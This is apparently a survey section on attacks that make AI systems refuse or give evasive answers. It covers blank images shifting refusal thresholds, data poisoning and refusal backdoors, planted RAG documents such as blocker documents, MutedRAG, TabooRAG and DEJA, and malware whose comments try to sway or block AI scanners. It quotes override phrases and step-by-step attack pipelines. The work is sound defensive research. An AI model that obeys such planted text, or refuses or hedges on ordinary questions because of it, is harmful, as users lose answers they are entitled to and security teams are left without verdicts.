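Even an image that nobody has optimised can change how often a model refuses. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white picture to text requests that never mentioned an image. They tested 17 open models, five of them both with and without reasoning, for 22 settings in total. The requests came from OR-Bench and included 1,319 that were harmless but sounded risky.

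The white picture made the model clearly stricter in 10 settings and clearly more permissive in 7. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate on the harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1%. Where refusals of harmless and harmful requests both clearly changed, they rose or fell together, as they would if a classifier's threshold had moved. Ordinary photographs had much the same effect, so the picture's content hardly mattered.

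It is hard to predict whether refusals will rise or fall, so an attacker who guessed wrong would make the model refuse less often. The standard 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL went from refusing 50% of the harmless requests to refusing 78%, while the reasoning version of the same model went from 51% to 28%. Reasoning doesn't always reduce refusals, though, because Kimi-VL's reasoning version refused more.

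This attack requires the least access of any in this section, but it's the least tested as an attack. Zhang, Feng and colleagues mainly considered people who attach pictures to their own requests. Someone who could attach a picture to another person's request, perhaps through an email that an assistant reads, might cause extra refusals on sensitive subjects. There is no reason yet to expect the same for everyday requests, since every request in the experiment was either harmful or chosen because it sounded risky. The finding matters more to operators, whose text-only tests may badly underestimate how often a model refuses when users upload pictures.

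### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can influence a model's training doesn't need access to each user's request. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu et al., 2023) studies an attacker who contributes examples to a public dataset but never touches the model. Developers use such datasets for fine-tuning, a short round of further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Anonymous volunteers write some of these datasets, so an attacker could realistically add a few bad examples.

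The AutoPoison method uses a second language model to write the bad examples. The attacker gives GPT-3.5 an ordinary question and tells it to explain why it can't answer, then deletes that instruction and keeps only the question and the refusal. Someone checking the dataset sees a normal question followed by a polite, relevant refusal.

AutoPoison's refusals were about as fluent as the original answers. They scored 3.68 on a standard measure of how predictable text is to a language model, where lower means more fluent, while the original answers scored 3.90. Refusals that all repeated one stock sentence scored 8.32, so a filter that removes clumsy text would have caught them before AutoPoison's.

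Shu and colleagues replaced between 1% and 10% of a dataset of 52,000 examples and fine-tuned three sizes of OPT, a family of early open models, on the result. The models learned to invent excuses for not answering questions that weren't in the training data. When asked which American state is the largest, one replied that it couldn't browse the internet. A question about how aeroplanes fly got the reply that a detailed answer would require a thorough understanding of aerodynamics. In 2023, such excuses could easily pass for the limits of a weak model. They would stand out in a current model, and any developer who ran an over-refusal benchmark would see the problem before release.

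Zhang and colleagues used far fewer examples, training models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service on 10 safe requests paired with refusals. GPT-3.5 then refused 57.4% of safe requests, but GPT-4o refused only 2.3%. The 10 examples seem to have been the whole fine-tuning set, so the result doesn't show that they would have the same effect among thousands of good ones. It applies to an attacker who controls the training job, such as an insider or a dishonest fine-tuning company.

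### Hidden triggers

A model that refuses everything will fail its first test, so a careful attacker would make it refuse only certain prompts. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, learned in training, that a particular trigger in the input activates. Zhang and colleagues trained one into a model by pairing safe requests with normal answers, and the same requests plus a polite, ordinary sentence with refusals. With that sentence at the start of the prompt, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of safe requests and GPT-4o refused 12.5%.

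They conclude that the backdoor is significantly more effective than plain poisoning. But they trained it on 20 examples instead of 10, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. They also don't report how often the models refused without the trigger, which determines whether the backdoor would stay hidden. The attacker now needs access to the training data and later to users' prompts, but the text in the template can be an innocent sentence instead of suspicious gibberish.

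In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) used five methods to plant refusals in four open models (Llama 3, Mistral and two sizes of Llama 2). With the trigger present, the models gave the planned refusal between 45% and 99% of the time. Without it, they did so at most 3.5% of the time. Four of the methods reached at least 82% on every model. The fifth produced all the weakest results, which Li, Huang and colleagues suspect is because its trigger was a number and so had little meaning for the model.

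One of those four, called VPI, ties the behaviour to a topic and succeeded between 91% and 99% of the time. In principle, the attacker then does not need access to anyone's prompts, because users set off the backdoor themselves when they raise the topic. A model might work normally until somebody asks about a certain company or election, and the refusal could look like a cautious policy on a sensitive subject.

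The attacker can distribute such a model without breaking into anything. Li, Huang and colleagues point out that anyone can modify a popular model and publish the result on a site such as Hugging Face. I think this is the most realistic route to a hidden refusal, although it reaches only people who choose the attacker's version over the original. It also lets the attacker choose what to target. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a later benchmark, includes planted refusals among its tests for models that accept images.

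Hidden refusals may be harder to find than experiments like these suggest. Both benchmarks train the model to give a fixed refusal, which an operator could search for in the logs. A backdoor that used AutoPoison's varied excuses would leave no repeated phrase to search for.

Separate filters learn from data too, and some developers retrain them quickly as new jailbreaks appear. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), poisoning 1% of the training samples made a safety classifier miss 87% of general harmful queries that contained a chosen concept. An attacker who can slip examples into such a filter's training data could presumably also cause false positives, as senders of word-filled spam did in SpamBayes.

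## Planted documents that silence question-answering systems

Many systems answer questions from documents that strangers wrote, such as web pages, forum posts and customer reviews. An attacker may be able to make one of these systems refuse to answer just by publishing a document, without touching the model, its training data or its settings.

Most such systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches documents and a language model answers from them. Suppose a review site has an assistant that answers questions about local restaurants. In advance, an embedding model turns each review into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a customer asks whether a restaurant is clean, the assistant turns the question into numbers the same way and fetches the *k* (often five) reviews that match it most closely. It then puts the question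 and the reviews into one prompt, and the language model writes an answer.

The owner of a dirty restaurant can't delete the bad reviews but can post a new one. To silence the assistant, the owner's post has to get into the top five, and the model then has to give no answer even though the other four reviews contain one:

$$P(\text{silenced}) = P(\text{fetched}) \times P(\text{no answer}\mid\text{fetched}).$$

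### Blocker documents

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call such a post a blocker document and its effect jamming. The attacker they consider can post and edit one document, ask the system questions and read the answers. The attacker doesn't know which models the system uses or how many documents it fetches, but knows the exact wording of the question.

Each blocker starts with the text of the question it targets, so that the search step finds it a close match. The tests used 100 questions from Natural Questions, with 2.6 million Wikipedia passages to search, and 100 from MS MARCO, with 8.8 million web passages. The search step fetched the blocker for its own question over 97% of the time and never for the other questions. This makes the attack hard to notice, but it also limits its reach, since a post targeting a question about cleanliness won't stop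 the assistant from answering questions about the service.

The rest of the blocker has to prevent the answer, and Shafran and colleagues tried three ways of writing it. The simplest is an ordinary indirect prompt injection, which tells the model to disregard the other documents and reply with a set refusal. Another is to ask GPT-4-Turbo for a short passage that would lead a model to refuse. These passages typically suggested that the facts were elusive or undisclosed. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes declined to write them. When Claude 3 Opus wrote them instead, success fell by about half, partly because Claude tended to produce ordinary descriptions that didn't prevent an answer.

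Their own method is an automated search, like those used to optimise strings in prompts, except that it uses only the system's answers. It starts with 50 exclamation marks. In each round, the program picks one position, tries 32 random replacements there, puts each version in the database and asks the system the question. It keeps the version whose answer is closest in meaning to the target refusal.

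The search took 160 rounds on average and tested about 5,000 versions of each blocker. This is practical in a laboratory, but a restaurant owner who edited a review that many times, waiting for the site to index each edit, would probably be noticed.

The researchers tried to make the model refuse for one of three stated reasons: it lacked the information to answer, the answer might encourage harmful content, or it couldn't provide false or misleading information. Only the second is about safety. The table shows how often the automatically built blockers jammed questions from Natural Questions with one of the study's two embedding models, excluding questions the system couldn't answer before the attack.

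| Model | Aiming for "not enough information" | Aiming for a safety refusal | Aiming for "false or misleading" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 60% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama-2-13b | 53% | 55% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| Vicuna-7b | 44% | 45% | 46% |
| Vicuna-13b | 37% | 40% | 34% |
| Mistral-7b | 44% | 33% | 32% |

These columns give the refusal the attacker wanted, which may not be the one the model gave. Shafran and colleagues counted any failure to answer as a success, and the search stopped once the words "I don't know" appeared. So the 72% for Llama-2-7b doesn't mean that it refused on safety grounds 72% of the time. Some of these blockers may have triggered a guardrail, while others may have just confused the model.

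Plain instructions often worked better than the search. On the same questions, instructions to say it lacked information jammed Llama-2-7b 90% of the time, and instructions to give a safety refusal jammed it 84% of the time, but instructions to cite false information worked only 34% of the time. The passages from GPT-4-Turbo jammed it 29% to 40% of the time. But plain instructions work only on models that follow instructions in retrieved documents, and developers are trying to prevent models from doing so.

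Blockers built for one model rarely worked on another. They jammed between 0% and 19% of questions when moved between the six models in the table, and at most 13% on larger models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Blockers built directly against GPT-4o jammed one of ten questions, and those built against GPT-4o-mini jammed three of ten, but ten questions are too few to say much about larger models.

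### Whether safer models are easier to jam

Shafran and colleagues report that models with higher safety scores were more vulnerable to jamming. They plausibly explain that safety tests partly reward a model for being reluctant to answer, and a blocker document exploits that reluctance.

The evidence is thin, though. The main comparison covers three 7-billion-parameter models and uses scores from DecodingTrust, a benchmark of toxicity, privacy and other aspects of trustworthiness. Llama-2-7b had the best overall score and was also the easiest to jam, while Vicuna and Mistral resisted jamming about equally well. Even if safety and jamming were unrelated, the model with the best score would have a one-in-three chance of being the easiest to jam. The Mistral score also came from a different version of the model than the one used in the jamming experiments.

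Another comparison by Shafran and colleagues supports the claim more than they suggest. SALAD-Bench, a different safety benchmark, ranks the two Llama-2 models as safest, followed by Llama-3, Mistral and the two Vicuna models. They say this ranking is unrelated to jamming resistance, but it is similar to their own list of models from easiest to hardest to jam: Llama-2-7b, Llama-2-13b, Llama-3.1, Vicuna-7b, Mistral, Vicuna-13b. If the two sizes of Llama-2 and of Vicuna are treated as tied on safety, the rank correlation between the lists is about 0.88, where 1 would mean the same order. Some tests in another benchmark, SafetyBench, are evidence against the claim because they rank Llama-2-7b as less safe than the others.

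There may well be a link, but comparing six related models can't establish its cause, because the Llama-2 models differ from Vicuna and Mistral in many ways besides safety training. A better test would be to make one model more or less cautious while keeping everything else the same.

### Defences against the early blockers

The automatically built blockers are easy to spot because most of their text is gibberish. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, averaged 291 for the blockers and 16 for ordinary documents. A perplexity filter could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but it wouldn't catch a blocker written as a plain instruction, because that is normal English.

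Rewording the customer's question before searching also helped. The search step still fetched most of the blockers, but they jammed only 2% to 16% of the reworded questions. This suggests the gibberish depends on the exact prompt around it, which would also explain why it transfers poorly between models.

Rewording a question can prevent it from being answered even when there is no attack. Depending on the model, 5% to 14% of reworded questions lost an answer that the original wording had received, while 6% to 10% gained one. In one case, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote a question about why people celebrate Holi in Hindi, and Llama-2-7b responded by explaining Passover instead.

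A blocker document is less effective when the system retrieves more documents. With ten documents instead of three, the jamming rate fell from 72% to 26% for Vicuna-7b but only from 60% to 51% for Llama-2-7b.

Shafran and colleagues also tested StruQ and SecAlign, which train models to resist injected instructions, on 20 questions. StruQ made plain instructions much less successful on two of three models, but the gibberish blockers usually worked better than without it. On Mistral, their success rate at triggering the safety refusal rose from 25% to 65%. SecAlign kept the success rate of both kinds of blocker at 20% or less on every model, but its developers acknowledge that it can also make a model ignore legitimate instructions.

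### Planting a forbidden request

An attacker can also design a blocker to trigger the model's guardrails. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, MutedRAG. After the question, the planted document tells the model to ignore what came before and respond to a new, openly harmful request. The attack works only if the model follows that instruction and its safety training then makes it refuse the new request.

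This needs no search, because the attacker can take harmful requests from a public benchmark. The basic version of MutedRAG, which plants one document per question, silenced over 60% of questions in 12 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. It worked best on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. It silenced 79% of HotpotQA questions to GPT-4, compared with about 25% on each of the other two datasets. As in the earlier study, "I don't know" counted as a success, so not every success was a safety refusal.

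Suo and colleagues also say that the attack needs fewer than one planted document per question, but this applies only to an attacker who has the embedding model's parameters and can write one document that matches several similar questions. On HotpotQA, 785 documents covered 4,232 questions and silenced 73% to 95% of them, depending on the model. On the other datasets, this version of the attack silenced at most 56%. The attack therefore achieved both headline results, over 60% success and fewer than one document per question, at the same time only on HotpotQA.

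A planted document that works against several questions would be useful to the restaurant owner, since customers ask about cleanliness in many ways. Rewording the questions didn't protect the system. On HotpotQA, it raised the success rate of the basic version of MutedRAG against GPT-3.5 from 95% to 97%. Fetching more documents also made the attack more successful. A duplicate filter missed the planted documents because no two were identical, but a perplexity filter could catch many of them because they jump abruptly from the question to the harmful request.

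Newer models mostly answer despite the harmful request. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*. It blocked answers to only 2% to 6% of questions put to GPT-5.2, compared with 68% to 75% for Llama-3-8B, an older and much smaller model. The gibberish blockers stopped GPT-5.2 from answering 20% to 25% of questions, but they need thousands of attempts on the target system.

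### Making an ordinary question look dangerous

Li and colleagues developed an attack called TabooRAG, which plants documents claiming that answering the question would be harmful. The documents don't give the model any instructions. In one example, the question is which tea brands are safe. The planted document describes an invented investigation into contaminated tea and suggests that naming safe brands could give buyers false reassurance. The restaurant owner might similarly invent a court case that restricts what anyone may say about the kitchen.

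The attacker never has to query the target. Instead, they build a small imitation of it, using models they can access:

1. A language model writes several documents to compete with the planted one. Some answer the question and others are merely related to it.
2. The same model summarises the question's topic and purpose, then looks up tactics that worked on similar questions.
3. It writes a candidate document in the style of an encyclopedia or legal notice, presenting the answer as a physical danger, a source of prejudice or a legal risk.
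4. The program checks that fewer than three competing documents rank above the candidate, then asks a stand-in model the question.
5. If the stand-in refuses, the document is ready and the tactic goes into the library. Otherwise the writer gets feedback and tries again.

This took an average of nine model calls per question, compared with about 3,900 for the gibberish search. Without the library, success against GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions fell from 76% to 46%.

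Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the stand-in and tested the finished documents on nine models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 itself, with 200 questions from each dataset. About 85% of the questions were unrelated to any sensitive subject. The table shows results for some of the models, again excluding questions the system couldn't answer before the attack.

| Model | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
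|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 59.6% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.2% | 65.0% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 69.3% | 65.5% | 77.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.6% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

With GPT-5.2, the attack failed mostly because the search step missed the planted document. On Natural Questions, the system fetched 82% of the planted documents, and a fetched document silenced the model about 93% of the time. The attack still worked on 78% of the questions after every document known to contain the answer was added.

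The GPT-5.2 figures may be somewhat inflated because GPT-5.2 also wrote the planted documents, and a model may be especially susceptible to text it wrote itself. When Qwen3-32B wrote them instead, the attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 fell but was still 60%, 56% and 69% on the three datasets.

"I don't know" counted as a refusal here too, and the prompt told models to say it when the documents contained no answer. To check whether these replies were really refusals, Li and colleagues took 212 of them, removed that instruction from the prompt and asked again. The model now refused explicitly in 206 cases, so nearly all of these replies seem to have been protective refusals.

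### Why the same document works on different models

Li and colleagues attribute TabooRAG's success to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that developers train their models to refuse much the same things. Its transfer results are very different from those of the gibberish blockers. Documents built with Llama-3-8B as the stand-in kept GPT-5.2 from answering 83% of questions, compared with 78% for Llama-3-8B itself.

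The models also tended to fail on the same questions. Among the documents the system fetched, a single shared pattern accounted for 37% of the variation between questions, after adjusting for each model's overall failure rate. Chance alone would rarely produce more than 15%. The pattern remained when the analysis included only one model from each developer's family.

This shows that the models share a weakness, but not necessarily that safety training causes it. Some planted documents may just be more believable than others, and those would fool many models whatever their training. Li and colleagues controlled for the words in each document but not for how convincing it was. In five open models, the documents pushed activations towards refusal, along the kind of direction that Arditi and colleagues had found, which is more direct evidence that safety training plays a role. Trying the same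 documents on versions of these models without safety training would be a stronger test.

One experiment did change how cautious the models were, by giving the system a more safety-focused prompt. If caution makes jamming easier, the attack should have succeeded more often. Its success rate rose on four models and fell on five. It rose from 62% to 81% on Llama-3-8B and from 64% to 75% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but fell from 69% to 57% on Qwen3.5-35B. So more caution can make a model easier to silence, but it doesn't do so reliably.

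### Defences against believable blockers

TabooRAG's documents read like ordinary prose, so their perplexity overlaps with that of genuine documents. The table shows how often the attack still made GPT-5.2 refuse to answer with other defences in place.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Reword the question | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
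| Drop documents that look like prompt injections | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
| Drop documents that seem irrelevant | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| Check that the documents justify the refusal | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| Reject uploads that seem implausible | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Reject uploads that resemble fake news | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

Each defence that helped on one dataset did little on another. Checking whether the documents justify the refusal fails because the checker also reads the planted document, which supplies the justification. Filters that drop documents can make things worse by removing a legitimate document and leaving the planted one.

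None of the defences in these experiments is designed to find the document that caused a refusal. After a refusal, a system could remove each of its five documents in turn and ask again. If removing one document brings the answer back, that document is suspect. This would require up to five extra answers, but only after refusals. An attacker who got two blockers into the top five could defeat this test, and it would sometimes flag a genuine warning, such as a notice that a drug is unsafe. A person or a separate check on the document's source would still have to decide whether the document was a blocker or a genuine warning.

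Operators can also limit who can add documents. A company that searches only its own manuals is much less exposed to planted documents than a review site. But a review site can't ban strangers' reviews, and a strict limit on new accounts would also silence some honest customers.

### Answers that say nothing

A refusal might not serve the restaurant owner well. A customer who asks about cleanliness and gets a safety warning may become suspicious and read the reviews. The owner would be better off if the assistant replied that opinions vary and that cleanliness depends on many factors.

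Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, use the term "soft failure" for a fluent, on-topic answer that avoids committing to anything useful. Their attack, DEJA, exploits the caution that models learn in training to produce such answers rather than refusals. The planted document might claim that sources conflict, that the matter is subjective or that the answer depends on unstated circumstances.

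A DEJA document begins with the question, followed by a passage that introduces the supposed difficulty and an ending meant to make the answer vague. A language model writes several versions of the ending, and the attacker tries each on the system. GPT-4.1 mini scores every answer for usefulness from 1 to 5. Scores below 2 count as refusals, and scores from 2 to 3.5 count as soft failures. The program keeps the versions that score closest to its target of 3, then revises or combines them. This usually takes only three to five rounds.

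Removing the introductory passage nearly doubled Llama-2-7b's rate of outright refusals on HotpotQA, from 13% to 24%. Zhang and colleagues think the model refuses when the subject changes abruptly and hedges when it changes smoothly.

With one embedding model, DEJA caused soft failures on 80% to 98% of questions that Llama-2 and Mistral models had answered usefully before the attack, and outright refusals on at most 14.5%. Among newer small models, the soft-failure rate was 79% to 100% for Llama-3-8B and 41% to 77% for Qwen3-4B. Documents built for Llama-2-7b also caused soft failures in 71% of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 67% from GPT-4.1 mini and 47% from Claude 3.5 Haiku. All of these models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so DEJA's effect on current systems is less certain than TabooRAG's.

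The rates also depend on what counts as useful. In a separate check on one model and dataset, the soft-failure rate ranged from 81% to 91%, depending on which of four language models judged the answers. Four graduate students who scored a sample of answers broadly agreed with GPT-4.1 mini's judgments. The exact figures are uncertain, but the drop in usefulness seems real.

A sudden rise in refusals can alert an operator that something is wrong, but DEJA causes no such rise. A standard refusal classifier found essentially no refusals in the attacked answers, and the answers contained no harmful content for a safety filter to catch. The planted documents were also hard to spot. On financial questions, they were more predictable to a language model than genuine documents, so a perplexity filter would have removed the genuine ones first. Removing documents one at a time after a refusal wouldn't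 help either, because there would be no refusal to trigger the check.

The system can't just learn to hedge less, because a good answer says when trustworthy sources disagree, and a model that always picked a side would mislead people. The mistake is treating the planted document's report of a disagreement as reliable. Fact-checking the answer may not reveal this, since a vague answer can be consistent with its source documents.

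A soft failure can be recognized by comparing the system's answer with the one it would have given without the planted document. An operator could check for this by regularly asking questions with known answers and comparing the results over time. But Zhang and colleagues found that one document often affects only three to five related questions, so the operator's test questions would have to include some of those.

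## Malware that provokes AI scanners into refusing

To stop a question-answering system from answering, an attacker has to get a document into its search results. An attacker can skip this step with a malware scanner, because the scanner's job is to read files that attackers wrote.

### How a scanner reads a file

Security teams use language models to examine suspicious files because a model can often explain what a program does even when its author has scrambled the code. In the usual setup, as Cohen describes it, the scanning software sends the model a standing instruction to act as a malware analyst and say whether the file is dangerous, followed by the file itself. Scripts are already text, so the software can send them as they are. For compiled programs, it first extracts any readable text or uses another tool to turn the machine code back into something like source code. Check Point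 Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes setups in which the model also operates the analysis tools and sometimes has permission to run commands on the analyst's computer.

The scanner's model reads a file's comments as well as its code, so an attacker can add comments addressed to the model without changing what the malware does.

Some malware contains text arguing that the file is harmless, to get an AI scanner to clear it. Other malware contains material that a guardrail will refuse to handle, to keep the scanner from returning a verdict. The argument has to mislead the model, so it should work less often as models improve. A provoked refusal can work even if the model understands the file perfectly, because a separate filter may block its answer. However, a missing verdict helps the attacker only if the surrounding software lets the file through without one or the delay is useful.

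### Arguing that the file is harmless

Malware carried instructions meant to sway AI scanners before it carried text meant to make them refuse. In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a site that checks files with many antivirus products and shares them with researchers. The program contained text telling any AI model to forget its previous instructions, act as a calculator and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED". Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models of the time, o3 and GPT-4.1. Neither followed the instructions, and both continued the analysis.

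Skynet looked unfinished. It collected private files, for example, but only printed them on the screen. Check Point's Hendrik de Bruin told The Stack that it was "definitely not at a nation-state level of sophistication", and the company couldn't tell whether the author had included the passage as a serious attempt, an experiment or a joke.

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces the idea back slightly further, to a script that researchers call FRUITSHELL. The script gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer and is named after variables called `$apple`, `$banana` and `$cherry`. A two-line comment at the top tells AI systems they needn't analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers, although it contains no code that does so.

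Over the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, Fetterman's team at Cisco Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. This shows that the idea spread, but not that it worked. Copying two lines takes almost no effort, and the people who copied them may never have tested them.

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes a script that the company found on its hosting service in March 2026, with thousands of lines of notices, in several languages, assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe. To test the tactic, the company's researchers added varying numbers of similar comments to 100 scripts that they knew to be malicious or abusive and asked seven models to judge them, making 18,400 calls in all. One of the cheaper models flagged 90% of the original scripts but only 67% when they contained a small number of comments.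 Adding 1,000 comments tended to backfire. Another cheap model then flagged 91% of the scripts, apparently because so many assurances looked suspicious.

Cloudflare concludes that the comments work best when they make up less than 1% of a file. The models flagged 53% of those scripts on average, compared with 67% of scripts without comments. But even a few comments make up more than 1% of a file unless the file is fairly large, and the models did poorly on large files anyway. With or without comments, they caught nearly all the malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes and only 12–18% of those over 3 megabytes. File size may therefore explain much of the apparent effect of a low share of comments. The drop from 90% to 67% is better evidence because it compares the same scripts with and without the comments.

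The comments in the experiment weren't designed to cause refusals, but when a script contained 1,000 or more of them, two of the more capable models sometimes returned a refusal or garbled text instead of a verdict. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers when it calculated how detection varied with the share of comments, so those rates cover only usable answers. A security team would also want to know how often the scanner failed to give one.

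Attackers can also prevent a verdict by burying the malicious code. ESET, a Slovak security company, mentions an npm package that repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times before its malicious script. The author seems to have hoped to use up the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. This doesn't involve a guardrail, but a scanner that runs out of room fails to give a verdict, just as one that refuses does.

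### The Hades packages

The best-known case of a planted refusal trigger comes from Shai-Hulud, a family of worms that has attacked developers through npm and PyPI, the public libraries from which programmers download JavaScript and Python packages. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm steals passwords and access keys from their computer. The attackers can then use some of these keys to publish infected versions of other packages. In June 2026, a new branch called Hades reached PyPI.

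The malware arrived in two waves a few days apart. The Hacker News (2026) reported 37 malicious package files across 19 packages in the first wave. Each contained a small startup file that Python executes every time it starts, even if the developer never uses the package. The startup file downloaded Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and used it to launch the spyware, a heavily scrambled file named `_index.js`.

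The second wave came on 8 June. According to Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026), the attackers published infected versions of six widely used biology packages in under a minute. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, the main report on this wave, lists 23 new malicious versions of 18 packages. Besides the biology software, these include packages with AI-related names and packages whose names misspell those of popular ones, such as "rsquests" for "requests". By then, Socket had counted 471 malicious items across the whole campaign, 411 of them on npm.

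Some of the new packages hid the launcher in compiled code, where a reviewer reading only the Python source wouldn't see it. The spyware still opened with the comment about nuclear and biological weapons that Schneier on Security later publicized. According to Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, the comment begins with a statement that the model is running in an unrestricted mode with no safety guidelines.

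A guardrail may react to this opening as well as to the request for weapons, because jailbreaks often claim that the rules no longer apply. The attacker only needs the opening to look enough like a jailbreak to trigger the guardrail, whether or not the model believes its claims.

Socket infers the purpose from the text and its position, because nobody has published a statement by the malware's author. The inference is convincing because a comment about weapons has no other obvious use in a program that steals passwords. OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities, also describes the text in one of the packages as a way to trigger refusals in AI scanners.

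It is much less clear whether the comment protected any of the packages. Socket says the comment can cause refusals or confusion in "weak pipelines" that feed the beginning of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted, but doesn't identify a scanner that missed the spyware as a result. Researchers found the packages quickly, and Endor Labs quarantined all six biology packages within 30 minutes of publication.

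Socket also shows its own AI scanner correctly describing one of the malicious packages, langchain-core-mcp. But that package didn't include the comment that provokes refusals, so the result doesn't show that the scanner can withstand it. The comment was in `_index.js`, and the package contained only a launcher that searched the computer for a copy of that file from somewhere else.

### JFrog's test of one file

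Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, tested how a scanner responds to such a text. The test file came from an npm package in the same broad campaign. The package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data and don't need to run any code, but its spyware started as soon as someone installed it. The text planted at the top of the file resembled classified documents about weapon systems.

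Cohen's team gave the file to several models through chat websites, programming interfaces and the coding agent Claude Code, and ran local models on their own computer. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis every time, however the team supplied the file. Gemini's chat window correctly identified the malware, but a guardrail blocked its response through the programming interface. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and pointed out both the planted text and the scrambled code.

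In the blocked cases, the model often began an answer on the screen that noted the suspicious code and the planted text, and then a flat refusal replaced the whole answer. Cohen concludes that a separate safety layer had cut off a correct analysis. This explanation fits what the team saw better than a trained refusal, which would probably have come at the start.

Cohen's test doesn't show what triggered the filter. The answer may have quoted too much of the planted text, or the filter may have assessed the answer together with the file, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. A filter that works this way could block a harmless answer because of what someone else wrote in the input.

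Cohen says the results depended almost entirely on whether a guardrail screened the input before the analysis, but that may be too simple. OpenAI also uses safety classifiers, so ChatGPT may have succeeded because its filter classified this text differently. The model's ability can't explain the difference between Gemini's results, because the same model succeeded in one setting and returned nothing in another. A company could therefore mislead itself by trying a suspicious file in a chat window and assuming that its automated scanner would do equally well.

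The position of the planted text made little difference. Cohen explains that a filter that judges the whole input will react to the text even at the end of a file. Putting it first helps against agents that read a file in sections, which may stop before reaching any working code.

A test on one file can show that the trick is possible, but gives little evidence of how often it succeeds. The article doesn't give the exact model versions or the number of attempts with each, and Cohen warns that the results will change as companies adjust their guardrails. The timing probably also affected the results, since JFrog published the test on 15 June, six days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with unusually broad filters. However, the article doesn't confirm that Fable 5 was the Claude model tested. Tom's Hardware reports that a user on X asked Fable to scan the Hades file and got a message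 that the chat had been paused, which is consistent with Cohen's results but is only an anecdote. Anthropic has since made its biology filter much narrower, so a scanner built on Claude may now do better.

### GuardBreaker

By the end of August, the trick had appeared in an attack on a Ukrainian target by UAC-0099, a state-linked group aligned with Russia. ESET found it in the script that began the attack, where one of the comments asks for help with building a nuclear weapon. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that installs further malware. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker.

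Markovic (2026) reports in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* that UAC-0099 typically targets transport and energy companies. The group specialises in getting into networks, and has passed promising victims to Sandworm, a hacking unit with links to Russian military intelligence. Ukraine's national cyber-response team had already described the same chain of malware in July.

GuardBreaker is cruder than the Hades comment. It has no fake system instructions and, judging by the part that Markovic quotes, consists of a short request in broken English. That may be enough, because a request for a nuclear weapon only has to trigger a filter built to block that subject. Skynet had to persuade a model not to do its job, and failed. De Bruin's remark about Skynet's lack of sophistication was fair, but a capable group can still adopt an unsophisticated technique.

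ESET takes the comment as a sign that UAC-0099 expected the target's defences to include an AI system. In other recent attacks, the group's malware had checked whether the victim was running established analysis tools such as IDA and Wireshark, so the group clearly thinks about who might examine its files. But the comment could also have been an easy precaution, added without knowing what the target used. ESET calls it an attempt and doesn't report that any scanner refused because of it. GuardBreaker is therefore good evidence that a serious attacker wants to provoke refusals, though it provides no evidence yet that one has got past a defence this way.

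### How often planted text works

Fetterman's October 2026 study comes closest to giving a general success rate. It covers 84 malware samples that Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026, from four families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs.

The 35% figure isn't a refusal rate. Fetterman's category covers any malware with natural-language instructions meant to influence automated analysis, and an outcome can favour the attacker either because the model was persuaded or because it gave no answer. FRUITSHELL, for example, tries to persuade the model that the file is harmless, not to provoke a refusal. The 35% is also the result for the best techniques, so a typical attempt presumably does worse.

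A one-in-three chance would still be attractive for something that costs so little. How much it matters depends on whether the failures are random. Suppose planted text fools a scanner in 35% of runs, independently each time. If the scanner examines every file three times and raises an alarm when any of the runs finds malware, the text succeeds only when it works three times in a row:

$$0.35^3 \approx 0.04.$$

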